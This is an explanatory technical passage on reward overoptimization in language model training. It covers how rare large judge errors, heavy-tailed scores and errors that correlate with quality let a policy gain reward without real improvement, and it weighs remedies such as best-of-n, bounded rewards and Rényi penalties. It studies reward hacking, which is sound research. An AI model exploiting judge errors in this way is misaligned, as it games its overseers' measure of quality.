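A judge's average error can be small even when its errors on a few answers are very large. This is the intuition behind Fluri and colleagues' result that low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Suppose a judge's score is off by 0.01 on 99.9% of the starting policy's answers and 10 points too high on the other 0.1%. Its average error is 0.02. If all the answers are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of the overrated answers by about 22,000, so they make up about 96% of its answers.

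Best-of-n is safer at small n because it can make any answer at most n times as likely. If the average error is 0.02 points before selection, the average error on the chosen answers can't exceed 16 × 0.02, or 0.32 points, with n = 16. With n = 1,000, the limit rises to 20 points, which is too loose to offer any protection.

### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

Very large errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed scores, whose probability of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

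Suppose a policy behaves like its starting model, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer that scores above t. This raises its average score by about 10 points or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t)·log[(10/t) / P(score > t)].

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, P = 1/t³ | Light tail, P = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, the extra reward always requires about 10 nats of drift. With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward with almost no drift. If the high scores come from errors, the policy is hardly better than its starting model, because it behaves differently at most 1% of the time. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the drift.

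Bounding the scores solves this problem. If every score lies between 0 and 1, as in Preference As Reward, a policy can raise its average score by at most √(KL/2), or about 0.03 at 0.002 nats. The bound has to apply to each answer's score because, as Kwa and colleagues note, applying a sigmoid only to the policy's average score would still favor policies no better than the starting model. They also warn that bounding can introduce error where true quality has extreme values. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

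Another solution is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 16.1 as t goes from 1,000 to 100,000, while KL shrinks toward zero. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as 1/t³.

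Heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization seen so far. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were related.

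Such a relationship can do harm even when the judge is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the average. As the required score rises, nearly all the answers that reach it are middling ones with large positive errors. Their average quality approaches 1 and can go no higher, whereas with a perfect judge it would keep rising. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0, but the best of the middling answers are the most likely to get high scores. Averaging several judges would reduce the problem if their errors were independent.

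If a reward model scores longer answers higher, adding words still raises the score once an answer is so long that more words make it worse. Neither averaging nor bounding the scores changes this.
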